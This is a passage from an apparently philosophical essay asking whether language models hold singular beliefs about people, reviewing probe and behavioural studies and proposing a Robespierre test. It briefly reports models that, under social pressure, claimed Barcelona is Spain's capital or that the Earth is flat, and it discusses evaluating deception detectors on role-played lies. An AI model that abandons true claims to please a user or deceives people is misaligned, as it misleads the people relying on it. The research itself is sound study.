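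In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (July 2026) trained probes that separated real from invented names in every family of models tested. In two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM, the probes' scores also rose with an entity's popularity, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along one direction at a single layer raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero.

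Brzezinka also replaced the Polish question around a name with an English one, and the probes kept 96 to 101% of their ability to distinguish real names from invented ones. The names themselves stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model connects two names for one city, such as Londres and London, which Pierre doesn't realise are the same place.

The companion paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka 2026), separates recognising a name from getting the facts right. It tested four Bielik models on 504 questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, a third of them famous, a third obscure and a third invented. Under strict marking, the models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights gave fully correct answers about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and under more lenient marking 6, 16, 24 and 33. Accuracy depended strongly on model size,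 and Brzezinka concludes that accuracy develops separately from familiarity with a name.

A small model that recognises an athlete's name but gets his career wrong may be like Luke, whose belief about Peano is false but still about Peano. Or it may only recognise a string of letters and have no belief about anyone. The refusal experiments can't be used to decide between these possibilities, because we would expect the model to try to answer in either case.

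### Keeping facts with the right person

A model also has to distinguish between the people mentioned in a conversation. If a user writes that Lu teaches history, Mara teaches chemistry and Piet teaches music, the model must connect each subject with the right person. In influential early work, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a model links each name to its facts by adding the same pattern of numbers to both.

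Later research treated the ticket mainly as a record of position, so the model would find Mara's subject by looking for whatever came second. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested this on nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, using ten tasks. Position worked well near the beginning or end of a list but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds an item through the word paired with it, such as "music" through "Piet". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the item.

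This is better evidence of organisation than a familiarity signal, because it concerns which facts go with which name. But keeping track of a person takes more than keeping track of a place in a list. If a user describes Lu at the start of a conversation and later calls her "the woman at number 12", the model needs to join two entries that have different positions and share no words. And if two of the neighbours are called Lu, the model needs to tell them apart, but finding facts through the name could mix them up. Both abilities are part of having a file on someone, and experiments in which every item has its own name and appears once don't test either.

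### One number behind many answers

Interpretationists think what matters is whether beliefs explain behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether a single number inferred from some of a model's answers could predict its other answers.

Nine models each received 500 cases in each of three areas. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model responded to 16 prompts per case. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a scale, and 13 for a decision.

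Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has a degree of belief *z* about each case, and that its chance of deciding "yes" on prompt *j* depends only on *z*:

logit P(yes on *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

Here logit(*z*) means log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), and α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* are fixed for each prompt. Because β*ⱼ* is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a formula that could link *z* to the answers in any way would fit almost any set of answers.

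Twelve of the decisions came in equivalent sets. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). Suppose a model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease is 0.25. With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20% and the bet is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points, so the model should accept. With *r* = 2, the threshold is about 33% and the bet is worth −0.25 points, so the model should decline. It should make the same choices if a prompt instead states the threshold or describes how much worse one mistake is than the other.

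The strongest models came close to this. Smolin and Wilder measured how often their predictions put two cases in the right order (guessing would give 0.5). For highly capable models, the figure was between 0.8 and 0.95. A model's stated probability also predicted well, and for the best models it had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and they often required a higher probability when a decision was framed as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined for this.

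These are the best behavioural results so far for the view that models have something like beliefs, and they answer part of Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that behaviour reveals too little. But they don't show that the beliefs are singular. The kidney cases came from a health survey, and a model saw only a list of facts about each patient. It may have had a belief about that patient, or just the general belief that anyone with those test results has a 25% chance of disease. Either belief would give the same *z* and the same 16 answers. The bank's SmartCredit program raised the same doubt about Lucie.

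Smolin and Wilder also examined which entity has the belief. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. So two conversations with one model can end in different beliefs about the same patient, as we would expect if Chalmers is right to tie quasi-beliefs to conversations. But answers from one conversation still helped predict answers in another, so the shared weights matter too.

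### Knowing the rule about assertion

People usually judge a chatbot's beliefs by its statements. G. E. Moore noticed how closely assertion and belief are connected in people. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models understand why.

Twelve models rated sentences of this form, made from 200 simple statements and attributed to a speaker called Robin. The models generally rated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, but the ratings did depend on what Robin was doing. If a teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, she could sensibly read it out and say that she didn't believe it.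 In this setting, the models' acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the rises were 6 and 15 points.

These results look like an understanding of assertion, but most models gave inconsistent answers in a further test. Zheng and colleagues asked each model separately what Robin would say in various situations and which situations could explain her words. A listener who understands a speaker should give matching answers. For example, suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't help believing that it isn't. The Gemma models and Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when given that sentence, they listed this situation as a possible explanation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common.

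The models' written reasoning suggests why. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of cases, so they may have recalled a rule about a famous puzzle, though Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The study also tests how models judge Robin, not whether their own assertions express beliefs. But it suggests that a model can pass a well-known test by remembering it, which matters for anyone who plans to test a model with Kripke's examples.

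### Belief, acceptance and role-play

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs by looking inside a model unless they also study its behaviour in many settings. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer preparing a case may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake in a setting, whereas belief is meant to stay the same across settings and respond to evidence.

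An accepted claim could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria fairly well. It guides what a person does, it can concern any subject, and it has to fit with other things she accepts. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" will not separate the lawyer's two attitudes. To separate them, someone has to vary the evidence and the stakes one at a time, holding the other fixed.

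This is a good argument against relying on a single probe in a single setting, but it is less persuasive against probes in general, since researchers can run the same probe while varying the stakes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) did something similar, measuring how a probe's output for a statement changes when the preceding premise changes. Some sensitivity to the premise is desirable, because a believer should respond to evidence. But it is hard to tell whether the model treats a premise as evidence or merely proceeds as if it were true.

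Models often go along with what users tell them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five obvious truths, using social pressure and general scepticism but no evidence. Some models from October 2025 agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after a user persuaded them that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Others ended up saying that the Earth is flat. The models from February 2026 held out longer, but the team still found ways to make models abandon or suspend the true claims. These examples show that such conversations can happen, but they don't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues also caution that a change in what a model says doesn't reveal what happened inside it. A model that says "Barcelona" under social pressure may still represent Madrid as the capital.

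Fiction makes interpretation harder still. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss experiments in which researchers ask a model to play a deceptive character and then treat its false statements as lies. It is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just following an instruction to act. In other cases, the prompt seems to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend giving the model closely related prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose a user asks for a letter that Robespierre wrote from exile in 1799, and the model produces one. The user could then ask, in the same conversation, whether a museum should buy such a letter. If the model says it must be a forgery, it was only playing along when it wrote the letter.

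In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The models answered correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup. According to the study, the two colours occupy the same kind of slot in the activations, and a separate mechanism selects which one to use. Steele's page on the paper reports that, in three models, moving the slot's contents from a question about Anna's belief to one about the real cup, or vice versa, shifted the answer 87 to 95% of the way. A probe that read only the slot would find "blue" without showing whether that was the cup's colour or only what Anna thought. A search for a model's beliefs about Robespierre that used such a probe could therefore find the beliefs of a character in a story instead.

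### A proposed test

The experiments above don't directly test whether a model's beliefs about a person are singular or merely descriptive. The test proposed below is meant to do so. It adapts Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, adding an alias and a namesake.

Experimenters would write three sets of false documents about Robespierre:

- **A false description.** Newly found papers show that an unknown clerk, Jules Mercadier, wrote Robespierre's speeches and made all his decisions. Robespierre was a figurehead.
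- **An alias.** Robespierre signed his private letters "Corvelle". A separate document, which doesn't mention Robespierre, says that Corvelle broke his wrist in 1788.
- **A namesake.** A clockmaker in Lyon was also called Maximilien Robespierre, and he kept bees.

If the model's belief is singular, the model should keep applying its information to Robespierre, even if someone else turns out to fit the description it associates with him. If the belief is descriptive, the model should apply the information to whoever fits that description. The description might be based on the man's deeds ("whoever ran the Committee of Public Safety") or his name ("whoever is called Maximilien Robespierre"), and these lead to different predictions.

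| What the model reads | Question | Singular belief | Description by deeds | Description by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false description | Where did Mercadier grow up? | The documents don't say | Arras, Robespierre's home town | The documents don't say |
| The alias, then the false description | Who broke his wrist, the figurehead or the clerk? | The figurehead | The clerk | The figurehead |
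| The namesake | Did the politician keep bees? | There is no reason to think so | There is no reason to think so | Yes, or the model confuses the two men |

Only the singular hypothesis predicts that the model will keep the right facts with the right man in all three rows. The wrist question is also useful because it mentions neither "Robespierre" nor "Corvelle", so a model that had only learned which words go with those names should have difficulty answering it.

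The test needs a comparison with a belief that is clearly descriptive. The documents could say that the deputy who voted last, whoever he was, spent that night at a certain inn. Historians used to think that this was Morel, but a new record shows that it was Dupont. Here the information should follow the description, so Dupont stayed at the inn. Let *k*(name) be the share of trials in which information stays with the original man after the false description of Robespierre, and let *k*(description) be the share in which it stays with Morel. The singular hypothesis predicts that

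*k*(name) − *k*(description)

will be close to 1. If the model treats "Robespierre" as short for a description of his deeds, the difference will be close to 0. A model that simply resisted all new information would also get a difference near 0, because it would leave the inn with Morel.

The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. Models' training data includes discussions of Gödel and Schmidt, so models might recall Kripke's verdict just as they seem to recall Moore's rule. The documents should therefore look like ordinary historical research, and the experimenters should check any written reasoning for mentions of Kripke. They should ask each question in many wordings and in fresh conversations. They should also test the documents both in a prompt and by training a copy of the model on them, because a model may treat a prompt as a story to play along with. Asking the model to make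 a decision that depends on the claim, such as how to label a box in an archive, would help show whether it has accepted the claim only for the sake of the conversation.

Researchers with access to the weights could also run a version of this test on the model's activations. Models seem to gather facts about someone at the last token of the name, so the researchers could copy the activations there from "Corvelle" to "Robespierre" in another prompt. If the model has one file for both names, its answers should change very little. Copying the activations from the clockmaker's name should change them a lot.

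A model could fail parts of the test and still have singular beliefs. People also confuse namesakes and forget aliases, and the model that merged the two Nora Pellings may have had a file on one of them. A perfect score wouldn't rule out every descriptive hypothesis either. The model might be using a long description that combines Robespierre's name, deeds and home town, and allows some of them to be wrong. It might also be using Lewis's kind of description, "the person from whom this name came to me", which would keep the information attached to Robespierre in every row. The test can exclude simple descriptions, but a descriptivist who adjusts the description after seeing the results can always fit them.

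### What a perfect score would leave open

If a model passed every part of the test, that would be good evidence that it keeps a file of information it treats as being about one man, and that the file survives the loss of the descriptions that made him famous. In Sawyer's terms, its beliefs would have singular form. But a model could score equally well on the forged deputy Tivolet, because the historians' books would give it a file on him and the experimenters could write false documents about him too, and in that case its beliefs would have singular form but no object.

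The chance duplicate would also pass the test, and the test documents would give it its first link to Robespierre. The experimenters could avoid creating that link only by using a test that leaves him out, and the duplicate would still match its twin on that test.

Training records could settle some of what the test leaves open. They could show that the trained model's information came from books about a real politician, that the story of the wrist came from the experimenters, and that the duplicate had no training at all. But people who disagree about whether a singular belief requires a causal link can agree about all these records and about every answer that either system gives. They would still disagree about whether the duplicate had a belief about Robespierre before anyone mentioned him to it.
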